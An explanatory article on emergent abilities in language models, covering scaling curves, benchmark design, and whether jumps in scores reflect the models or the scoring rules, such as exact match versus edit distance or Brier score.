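# Emergent capabilities in language models, and how benchmark datasets find or miss them

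## What emergence and benchmarks mean for language models

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Around 2020, researchers began to notice abilities, such as three-digit addition, that appeared in large models but seemed to be missing from small ones. They came to call these emergent abilities. Most of the evidence for them comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A sudden rise in benchmark scores can reflect a change in the models or a peculiarity of the test, and researchers still disagree about how much each contributes.

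### How a language model learns to predict text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes how models are trained in an explainer on emergence. A model starts as a mathematical function with random numbers, called parameters. A procedure called backpropagation then adjusts them to make the function more likely to turn inputs into the desired outputs. For a language model, the desired output is the next token in the training text. Trained models learn that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" needs an object, though nobody enters either fact directly.

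A model that predicts the next token can be tested on many tasks, because a tester can phrase them as text to continue. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a model translates a phrase by correctly continuing "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is ...".

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained it along with seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million. The other common measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, put the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP and the 175-billion-parameter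 one at 3.1 × 10²³. Both parameters and compute grow by a factor of about 13.5 between those two models, as expected if both were trained on the same amount of text.

"Scale" can mean a model's parameter count or the compute used to train it, and the two do not always increase together. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but took a similar amount of compute to train. Wei and colleagues concede that no single number measures every aspect of scale.

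Training also needs a measure of how badly the model is predicting. This is the cross-entropy loss, the penalty a model pays for giving low probability to the correct next token. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At 0.01 it is 4.6, and at 1 it is zero. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is $e^L$. A loss of 2.3 means a perplexity of about 10, the same uncertainty as a choice between ten equally likely tokens.

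The loss falls with scale in a very regular way. A scaling law is an equation for that fall, typically a power law such as

$$L(C) \approx a\,C^{-b}$$

with $C$ the training compute and $a$ and $b$ constants that researchers fit to the data. If $b$ were 0.05, say, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11 percent. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, and Wei and colleagues note that such trends have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can therefore train a few small models, draw the line and read off roughly what loss a much larger model will reach.

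The developer cannot tell from the loss which tasks the larger model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all the text, and the digits of correct sums are a tiny share of the internet. A model could therefore go from getting nearly every sum wrong to getting nearly every one right with little change in the average. According to CSET, text prediction improves smoothly, but performance on individual tasks is more uneven.

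### What a benchmark consists of

In the three-digit addition example, the benchmark's items are sums with their correct answers. The prompt is the text the model receives for each item, such as a question followed by a blank. The scoring rule is the function that turns the model's output into a score. A common rule is exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer equals the target and 0 otherwise. For 347 + 285 the target is 632, so an answer of 633 scores 0, the same as an unrelated word. The benchmark score is the average over all the items.

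Interpreting a benchmark score also requires knowing the chance level, the score that random guessing would get. It is 25 percent on questions with four answer options and 50 percent on yes-or-no questions. The sum of two three-digit numbers is between 200 and 1,998, so a random guess in that range is right about once in 1,800 tries, and the chance level is practically zero. A score of 26 percent would therefore be very little evidence of ability on a four-option test, but strong evidence on the addition problems.

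A model's benchmark score depends partly on the prompt. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 in three ways. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains several solved examples of the task (typically 10 to 100 in their tests), followed by the item to solve. One-shot prompting gives a single example, and zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so any improvement from the examples comes from having them in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent zero-shot, 68.0 percent one-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot.

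Part of the reason is that an instruction alone can leave the task unclear. Brown and colleagues point out that the request to "make a table of world records for the 200m dash" would puzzle a person too, because it doesn't specify what the table should contain or how it should look. They also found that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often widened as models grew. A different prompt can therefore change the shape of a scaling curve (a plot of performance on one task against scale) as well as its height.

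### Two meanings of "emergent"

The idea that quantity can turn into quality is old, but machine learning researchers usually trace it to *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the universe from them. He argued that large collections of particles do not behave like "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles", and that each level of complexity brings new properties that need their own research.

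One of Anderson's examples is the ammonia molecule, a small pyramid that turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, flips at a tenth of that rate. There is no reason to expect a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms to flip at all. The same laws govern all three molecules, but the flipping gradually disappears as the molecules get larger. Anderson also discusses abrupt changes, called phase transitions, but these are mathematically sharp only in the limit of infinitely large systems.

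The word "emergence" does not appear in Anderson's essay. In *Emergence*, a physicist's review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) credits the word's first scientific use to the philosopher George Henry Lewes in 1875 and reports that Anderson did not use it in print until 1981.

The word "emergence" soon had two meanings in work on large language models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) used it for behavior that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Its main example was GPT-3's capacity to take on a new task from a prompt, which nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) replied that this was really the definition of a self-organizing system. He took emergence to be a qualitative change in behavior that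 comes from varying a quantity, and he borrowed Anderson's title for this idea. Ice melting as the temperature rises is one example. He thought arithmetic in GPT-3, which appeared over a 30-fold increase in model size, was another.

Steinhardt originally used "emergence" for gradual changes as well as sudden ones. In his January 2022 post, *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, it included the specialization of labor as populations grow, while "phase transition" was reserved for sharp changes, such as a critical mass of uranium. That distinction was soon lost. Wei and colleagues adapted his definition to abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. CSET observes that this definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the rest of the paper relies on both.

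CSET distinguishes two meanings of "emergent." If it means that nobody designed the behavior, everything a neural network can do is emergent, because programmers specify only its basic structure and the training algorithm. If it means that the ability appeared suddenly and unpredictably with scale, only some abilities qualify, and perhaps none do. For example, if a model family's French improves slightly with every increase in size, that ability is emergent only in the first sense. Developers can also train for a skill on purpose and still find a threshold. In the eight-digit addition example that Wei and colleagues list, fine-tuning on written-out steps helped only above about 40 million parameters.

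Few people dispute that language models develop abilities nobody designed, but testers learn little from this except that they have to look for those abilities. The claim that abilities appear suddenly as models scale is an empirical one about scaling curves, and it could turn out to be false. Much of the public confusion comes from switching between these two meanings of emergence. CSET cites a *60 Minutes* voiceover about AI systems "teaching themselves skills", which was never part of any scientific definition of emergence.

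Researchers on language models usually call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolation from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Some complexity scientists set a stricter standard. For Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, emergence involves new higher-level properties that a simpler theory, with far fewer variables, can describe in place of the detailed mechanism. A steep line on a graph is not such a theory. McKenzie similarly complains that researchers on language models are still struggling to find measures like those in physics, where an agreed quantity usually marks the onset of a new state of matter.

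### A score and a capability

That definition is about abilities, but a benchmark produces scores. We can write a score as $s(M, D, p, r)$, where $M$ is the model, $D$ the set of items, $p$ the prompt and $r$ the scoring rule. The score may change if any of these four changes. By contrast, "the model can add three-digit numbers" means roughly that there is *some* workable way of asking under which the model reliably gets such sums right.

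A claim that a model has a capability is much easier to support than to refute. One prompt that works is good evidence for the claim, but a prompt that fails shows only that this prompt didn't work, and there are always others to try. CSET therefore holds that evaluations can generally show the presence of a capability but not its absence. Its example is a tester who searches by hand for a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards and finds none, though an automated search might still find one.

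High scores can also overstate a model's ability. Test items often appear on the public web, and a model trained on them may be recalling answers. Brown and colleagues checked GPT-3 for this and found little effect on most datasets, but for a few they withheld the result or marked it with an asterisk. They also warn that a model fine-tuned on one benchmark can score at a nominally human level and still be worse at the underlying task than its score suggests.

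A claim that an ability emerged at a certain scale includes two claims: that the larger model has the ability and that smaller models lack it. For example, if addition is said to emerge at 13 billion parameters, a good score supports fairly well the claim that the 13-billion-parameter model can add. The evidence that smaller models cannot is usually only a series of near-zero scores from one prompt and one scoring rule. If a smaller model could have added with a better prompt, or was already getting most of the digits right, the jump in the score overstates the change in the model. I would not conclude from this that all the jumps are artifacts.

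 A scaling curve alone cannot settle the matter either way.

### Why scale is no longer the only axis

The eight GPT-3 models shared a basic design and training recipe, so size was almost the only thing that could explain differences in their scores. But size alone did not determine when an ability would appear. Steinhardt compared translation in GPT-2 and GPT-3 and concluded that the model size needed can depend on the training data. He also described a 2021 experiment on "grokking", in which small networks learned logic and mathematics problems. After 1,000 training steps, they solved the training problems perfectly but scored close to zero on new ones. Accuracy on new problems began to rise sharply at around 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million, although the networks stayed the same size.

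After next-token training, developers now commonly apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a judge rates the attempt, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. Two models with the same number of parameters can have quite different skills after this stage.

Models also differ in how much they compute while answering. A model that writes out intermediate steps before its final answer uses more computation on the question and often does better. CSET notes that telling a model to "think step by step" can greatly improve its performance on mathematical tasks without further training. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a broader shift from learning during training toward learning during use.

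Tools also affect what a benchmark measures. van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic system as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls outside programs, tracks the task's state and loops until the task is complete. If a model can use a calculator through its harness, a test of three-digit addition mostly measures whether it calls the calculator.

The expression $s(M, D, p, r)$ therefore needs at least two more entries, one for the computation allowed at answer time and one for the harness. When a new system scores far above an older one, the cause may be its size, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or tools, but on a plot of scores against parameters or training FLOP, the whole gain looks like an effect of scale. To isolate the effect of scale, a tester needs a family of models that differ in size and in as little else as possible.

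## Finding a jump by running one benchmark on models of many sizes

To look for an emergent ability, a tester runs the same test on every model in a family and plots the scores against scale. Most known examples were found this way.

### The procedure, worked on three-digit addition

The tester starts by choosing a family of models, such as the eight GPT-3 models, each of which OpenAI trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Wei and colleagues estimate that the largest took about 1,400 times as much compute to train as the smallest.

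Next, the tester gives every model the same problems. Brown and colleagues did this with ten arithmetic tests they wrote for GPT-3, each with 2,000 problems. For three-digit addition, they drew both numbers at random from 0 to 999.

The prompt also has to stay the same for every model. Brown and colleagues phrased each problem as a question ("What is 48 plus 76?") and put solved examples in front of it. On four-digit addition, the largest model scored 4.0 percent with no examples, 14.0 percent with one and 25.5 percent with the full few-shot prompt. If a tester gave the examples only to the largest model, much of its lead over the others would come from the prompt.

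The benchmark was scored by exact match. Under this rule, the tester runs models of every size, including those that will almost certainly fail, because those models' scores form the flat part of the curve.

Researchers then plot the scores, usually against training compute on a logarithmic scale. Plotting them against parameter count would look nearly the same for GPT-3, but not for every model family. In LaMDA, a Google family of dialogue models, the 262-million-parameter model took slightly more compute to train than the 453-million-parameter one, so those two points swap places when the axis changes.

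The last step is to compare the scores with chance. Guessing would get about one of the 2,000 problems right. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that every GPT-3 model below 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent.

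Eight percent is about 160 correct answers, far more than guessing would give but too few for practical use. Wei and colleagues still record three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, because their catalogue lists the first model size at which accuracy is clearly above chance. That size can be well below the one at which the ability becomes useful.

A high score could also come from memorized sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The model's wrong answers often left out a carried 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

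Running the same benchmark on a second model family shows that arithmetic does not appear at a fixed amount of compute. BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests described below, has an arithmetic task that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's accuracy on it rises above near zero at about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA's at about 10²³ (68 billion). The 29-billion-parameter LaMDA took almost exactly as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, but its accuracy was still near zero.

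The effect of size is also harder to isolate in the LaMDA models than in the GPT-3 models. Google trained the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA model on more than twice as much text as the 29-billion-parameter one, so the jump between them could come partly from the extra text.

### How the catalogue of jumps grew

The GPT-3 paper showed this basic pattern in 2020. At 13 billion parameters, the model solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10 percent of the time. At 175 billion, it was perfect on two-digit addition and got 94.2 percent on three-digit subtraction, but only 9 to 10 percent on five-digit problems. Problems with more digits therefore needed larger models.

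Brown and colleagues also had GPT-3 recover words from scrambled letters. Scores on most of these tasks grew fairly smoothly with model size rather than jumping, but no version of the model could restore a word spelled backwards.

In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues presented the arithmetic result with two others. One was on MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects such as law, history and mathematics. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, where guessing would score 25, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60. The other was on a Google family of models that write programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 percent at 68 billion parameters to 13 percent at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in model size. This example seems weaker to me than to them, because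 most of the larger model's programs were still wrong.

They found it interesting that all this happened while the loss fell as predicted. They compared the loss to a seasonal average temperature, and performance on a single task to the temperature on a particular day, which is much harder to predict.

BIG-Bench allowed a much broader search than the three examples above, which could be isolated cases. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes it as a list of 204 tasks from 450 researchers. Contributors tagged the tasks with keywords such as "common sense" or "multilingual", and testers ran the same tasks on several model families. On some tasks, scores stayed near zero as models got larger and then jumped, which the BIG-Bench researchers called "breakthrough" behavior.

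Wei and colleagues took four of their eight main examples from BIG-Bench: the arithmetic task, transcribing from the phonetic alphabet, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The other four were MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods), a task about directions in a grid made of text, and Word in Context, a test of word meaning.

They also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by the shape of their curves. A task counted as emergent if scores stayed near random up to some scale and then rose well above random. They admit that "near-random" is partly subjective, so two of them sorted the tasks together and published the full lists. They classed 58 tasks as improving smoothly, 67 as emergent and 45 as tasks on which no model beat chance. The remaining 40 fit none of these groups, for instance because they had too few items or because larger models did worse.

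According to Quanta Magazine, most BIG-Bench tasks improved smoothly, which seems to conflict with those counts. PaLM, a later Google family with up to 540 billion parameters, may explain the difference. Of the 67 emergent tasks, 42 rose above chance only with PaLM. Without it, those tasks would have counted as flat, and smooth tasks would have outnumbered emergent ones by more than two to one. The number of emergent abilities found with a benchmark therefore depends on the size of the largest model tested.

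The sorting showed no clear pattern in which tasks jump. Analogies and word meanings had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic and mathematics had fairly low shares, which surprised Wei and colleagues because arithmetic had been the first famous case. BIG-Bench's arithmetic tasks fell into four different groups. "Simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, "modified arithmetic" was emergent, "multistep arithmetic" was flat, and "arithmetic" went under "other" because it emerged at only a billion parameters. The claim that arithmetic emerges at 13 billion parameters therefore describes only one of these tests.

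The catalogue includes techniques as well as tasks. Wei and colleagues call a technique emergent if it helps only above some scale. They report this for chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps. They also report it for fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, which made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks but improved much larger ones. The scales at which the catalogue's abilities and techniques emerge range from 40 million to 540 billion parameters.

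### Putting a number on the steepness

Sorting 210 curves by eye is slow, and another pair of researchers might sort some of them differently. The BIG-Bench researchers introduced two numbers to describe a curve's shape, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas. Let $y_1, \dots, y_{n+1}$ be the scores in order of model size, and let $d_i = y_{i+1} - y_i$ be the $n$ steps between neighboring sizes. Breakthroughness $B$ and linearity $L$ are

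$$B = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}(d_i^2)}}, \qquad L = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}(d_i^2)}}$$

where $I$ is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score comes from a smaller model than the lowest does.

If five models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, the range is 39 and the steps are 1, 1, 1 and 36. The median squared step is 1, so breakthroughness is 39/√1 = 39. The mean squared step is about 325, so linearity is 39/√325, or about 2.2. If the models instead score 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, every step is 10, and breakthroughness and linearity are both 40/10 = 4.

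The two numbers differ because one large step barely affects a median but dominates a mean of squares. With $n$ steps, linearity reaches its maximum of $n$ only when all steps are equal, and it is $\sqrt{n}$ when the whole rise happens in a single step. Five models have four steps between them, so those values are 4 and 2, and the 2.2 in the first example is close to what a rise in a single step would give.

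Breakthroughness has no such ceiling. If the scores were 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 40, the plot would look almost the same as before, but breakthroughness would be 390 instead of 39. If the first four scores were identical, the formula would divide by zero. A tester can use breakthroughness to choose which of 200 curves to examine more closely, but a value of 390 doesn't mean a task is ten times as emergent as one with a value of 39.

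Neither formula uses the distance between model sizes, only their order. This matters because many families have large gaps. The compute estimates of Wei and colleagues show how much scale lies between the first model above chance and the next smaller one in its family:

| Test | First model clearly above chance | Next smaller model in the family | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
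| Arithmetic (BIG-Bench) | GPT-3, 13 billion | 6.7 billion | 1.9-fold |
| Arithmetic (BIG-Bench) | LaMDA, 68 billion | 29 billion | 5.2-fold |
| Word in Context | PaLM, 540 billion | 62 billion | 8.7-fold |
| Text-grid directions | GPT-3, 175 billion | 13 billion | 14-fold |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher, 280 billion | 7.1 billion | 43-fold |
| MMLU | Chinchilla, 70 billion | 7.1 billion | 66-fold |

A jump between neighboring points on the MMLU curve could therefore be a gradual climb over a 66-fold increase in compute. GPT-3's rise from 8 to 80 percent on three-digit addition could also be gradual, because it falls in the widest gap between model sizes in that family.

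A gap in model sizes can greatly change breakthroughness. For example, if eight models, each twice the size of the one before, scored 1, 2, 3, 4, 13, 22, 31 and 40, breakthroughness would be about 4.3. Without the three models that scored 13, 22 and 31, the remaining scores would be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40, and breakthroughness would be 39.

The openly available Pythia models have smaller gaps between sizes. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) tested ten of them, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on learning from examples in the prompt. In one setting, accuracy rose from 5.2 percent in the smallest model to 17.5 percent at 70 million parameters, 51.8 percent at 160 million and 95.8 percent at 410 million. The five larger models all scored between 93.7 and 99.6 percent. Without the 160-million-parameter model, accuracy would have appeared to jump from 17.5 to 95.8 percent.

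Breakthroughness for the ten scores is about 29, which is high. But the curve is hardly flat at the small end, because the scores more than triple over the first three models. The median step is small mainly because the six largest models all score close to the maximum. A tester still has to look at the plot to tell whether small models lacked an ability.

Both numbers also depend on the scoring rule. Three Stanford researchers argue that many jumps disappear when partly correct answers earn credit, according to Quanta Magazine. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the scoring rule explains some reported jumps but not all. Zhao and colleagues are also concerned that these plots usually rely on a single training run at each size.

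### When a flat curve suggests the wrong cause

Each item in Word in Context has two sentences that share a word, and the model must decide whether it means the same thing in both. For "She sat on the bank of the river" and "He paid the check in at the bank", the answer is no. Guessing gives 50 percent, and the largest GPT-3 model scored 49.4 percent with 32 solved examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings of the prompt without success, and noticed that GPT-3 was also weak at other tasks that required comparing two pieces of text.

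According to Wei and colleagues, Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design limited its score. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so when it processes a word in the first sentence, it cannot yet use the second. A bidirectional model can use the text on both sides of a word, and Brown and colleagues suggested training one of about GPT-3's size. They had some reason to think this would help, since BERT-Large, a much smaller bidirectional model, scored 69.6 percent on the same test. However, the comparison was uneven because researchers had fine-tuned BERT-Large on the task, while GPT-3 had only seen examples in its prompt.

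Then Google trained PaLM, which also reads from left to right. Its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with about eight times the compute of the largest GPT-3, beat chance when given one solved example, so the design had not made the task impossible. A tester would see a flat curve whether this kind of model could never do the task or none of the models was large enough yet, and the scores up to 175 billion parameters could not distinguish between the two.

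PaLM's success shows that a left-to-right model can pass, but a bidirectional one might have passed with far less compute. The comparison didn't hold the training data and method constant while changing only the design, so I think the usual conclusion, that models only needed more scale, goes a little too far.

The number of examples in the prompt can also affect whether a jump appears. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes another left-to-right model, nearly as large as PaLM. On Word in Context it scored 48.59 percent with no examples, 51.25 percent with one and 58.46 percent with several. A tester who used several examples might have reported that the ability had emerged, even though the one-example score would have extended the flat line to 530 billion parameters.

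Even that few-shot score calls for caution, because GPT-3 reached about 55 percent on the development set, the items researchers use while working on a model, but scored at chance on the separate test set. With no examples, GPT-3 scored 0.00. Guessing on a yes-or-no test would be right about half the time, so a zero points to a problem with the form of the answers or the scoring.

### When a smaller model beats a larger one

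A threshold measured in one model family can also be too high for a later one. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while two older models, the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, stayed close to it. The tasks include spotting anachronisms, guessing a film from emoji, solving logic grid puzzles and answering questions in Persian. PaLM 62B also took less compute to train, about half as much as LaMDA and slightly less than GPT-3.

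These tasks do not need more than 175 billion parameters, although the older models' results alone could have suggested that they do. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and they mention design differences such as splitting numbers into separate digits. PaLM was also trained on 780 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. Finding out which of these differences mattered would require training large models that differ in one respect at a time, which Wei and colleagues considered too expensive.

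Estimates of how large a model must be for a technique to work also changed. Instruction fine-tuning first seemed to need at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

Smaller models can now do three-digit addition too. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3 gets about 99 percent of its addition problems right, with fewer parameters than the GPT-3 model that scored 8 percent. The tests differ, though. The Llama 3 test includes only sums between 200 and 999, and Llama 3 represents each of those as a single token, so it never has to produce an answer digit by digit. Having fewer parameters also doesn't mean that Llama 3 took less compute to train.

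Read carefully, the GPT-3 curve therefore shows that accuracy on three-digit addition rose above 1 percent somewhere between 6 and 13 billion parameters, in that model family, with few-shot prompts and exact-match scoring. People drop most of these qualifications when they repeat the result as "addition emerges at 13 billion parameters".

### A jump between product releases

Recent jumps often come from comparing different products instead of different sizes of model within one family. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus among the tasks on which no model beat chance. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. On a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, one model scored 3.0 percent in May 2025 and another scored 84.6 percent in February 2026.

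The change looks like a very sharp breakthrough when plotted by release date. It is good evidence that systems available in February 2026 could solve puzzles that defeated the May 2025 model, but we can't infer much about scale from it, because training methods and the test set-up changed along with the models.

To measure how much size contributed, a developer would have to train several smaller models with the newer system's recipe and test them on the same puzzles, with the same harness and computation per puzzle. If the small models also scored well, the recipe or the set-up would explain most of the rise. If they stayed near zero and only the largest succeeded, the jump would look much more like those in the 2022 catalogue.

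## Checking whether the jump comes from the scoring rule

GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition appeared when answers were scored by exact match, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that such scoring rules can make steady improvement look like a jump. A tester can check any claimed jump for this by scoring the same answers under a different rule.

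### How exact match bends a smooth curve

The argument starts from a family of models whose loss per token on the task, $\ell$, falls as a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

Here $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the probability of getting one token right is

$$p(N) = e^{-\ell(N)}$$

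which rises smoothly toward 1 as models grow. Now suppose that a correct answer has $L$ tokens, and that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L, \qquad \text{expected wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

For an answer of five tokens, the two rules give:

| Probability of each token being right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
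|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |

Each step down the table adds 0.2 to $p$ and removes one wrong token, but the first step raises the exact-match score by 14 percentage points and the second raises it by 42. The slope of $p^5$ is $5p^4$, which is about 0.3 at $p = 0.5$ and 3.3 at $p = 0.9$, so a small gain in $p$ raises the score about ten times as much for the better model.

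Suppose the loss is 2.77 at 100 million parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size. Five models from 100 million to 1 trillion parameters would have a $p$ of 0.06, 0.25, 0.50, 0.71 and 0.84. Their exact-match scores would be practically zero, 0.1 percent, 3 percent, 18 percent and 42 percent. Someone who tested only the first three would probably extend a nearly flat line and be surprised by the fourth. But the expected number of wrong tokens would fall from 4.7 to 3.8, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.8, with no obvious threshold.

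Schaeffer and colleagues add that the illusion of a jump is stronger when the test has too few items to distinguish 0.1 percent accuracy from zero, or when there are few large models to fill in the upper part of the curve.

### Multiple-choice questions work differently

The answer to a multiple-choice question is usually a single letter, so errors have no string of tokens to build up over. Any artifact has to come from a threshold instead. BIG-Bench's "multiple choice grade" gives 1 if the model puts more probability on the correct option than on any other, and 0 otherwise. The alternative that Schaeffer and colleagues tried is the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth:

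$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_{ij} - q_{ij})^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $k$ is the number of options per question, $q_{ij}$ is the probability the model gives to option $j$ of question $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. A lower score is better. For questions with two options, the score takes the simpler form $(1-q)^2$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct option.

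If $q$ rises through 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70 over four models, the multiple-choice grade is 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.09, with no unusually large drop between the second and third models.

A benchmark averages over hundreds or thousands of such questions, and its average rises sharply only if many of them flip from 0 to 1 at about the same model size. Different questions can cross the threshold at different sizes, which makes the average rise gradually. Real small models also score around 50 percent on two-option tests, whereas they would score 0 if they put slightly less than half their probability on every correct answer, as the simple version of the argument assumes. The scoring rule is therefore a weaker explanation for jumps on multiple-choice tests than for jumps on long exact answers.

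### What changed when they rescored real results

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, through OpenAI's public interface. They gave each model two solved examples and asked it to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed nearly flat as model size increased, then rose steeply. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved steadily with size. Scores also worsened with answer length as the formulas predict, roughly geometrically for exact match and roughly linearly for edit distance.

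The outputs stayed fixed, so the difference between the two curves cannot come from the models. But four models are only weak evidence that a curve is smooth, especially with a 26-fold gap between the largest two.

Partial credit can also reward skills other than addition. The sum of 4,812 and 3,967 is 8,779. A model that answers 8,123 has guessed the rough size of the sum, and edit distance gives it credit for the 8. If models first learn to write a number of the right length, then to estimate the leading digit, and only much later to carry, edit distance improves at every stage. The curve can therefore be smooth even if models learn the usual procedure for addition late and fairly suddenly.

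For their second test, they computed breakthroughness for the published results across BIG-Bench and found that at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules showed a possible jump. A separate list of jumps that researchers had labelled by hand included only four rules, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. They reasoned that if the jumps came from the models, the jumps should appear under all reasonable rules.

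The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how much of BIG-Bench used those two rules. If nearly all tasks did, nearly all jumps would fall under them whatever the cause. Several of the other 37 rules are specialized, such as a score for gender bias, and could hardly have produced many jumps in arithmetic or translation. The stronger argument is that BIG-Bench often scored one task under several rules, so a jump that appears under one rule but not another is evidence of the rule's effect.

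Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a search this wide will turn up some jumps by chance. About 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families make some 88,000 combinations. Their paper gives the total as about a million, which is roughly ten times too high.

Wei and colleagues had already tried partial credit on three BIG-Bench tasks that require written answers, and they reached the opposite conclusion. The jump remained under every scoring rule that BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words and phrases in an answer with those in a reference text.

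The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a scoring rule can give partial credit and still be far from linear. BLEU combines the match rates for single words, pairs, triples and runs of four by multiplying them, so one zero makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a three-word answer that matches its reference perfectly but scores 0 because it has no run of four words. In their simulations, BLEU and ROUGE both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 percent. A tester therefore has to work out how a rule responds to a steady change in errors before using it as the smooth comparison.

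The analysis of multiple-choice tasks used LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. On four tasks where LaMDA's performance jumped under multiple-choice grade, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

In their last test, they tried to make abrupt new abilities appear in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing the scoring rule. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the reconstructions with error below a chosen cutoff, the score stayed near zero and then rose steeply. Networks that read handwritten characters also appeared to improve abruptly when they earned credit only for classifying every character in a set correctly.

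The image experiments show that a scoring rule can make steady progress look like a jump, but they cannot show that this happened in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues are more careful about this than many people who cite them. They write that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, because those models were private at the time.

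### Whether the loss on the task really falls smoothly

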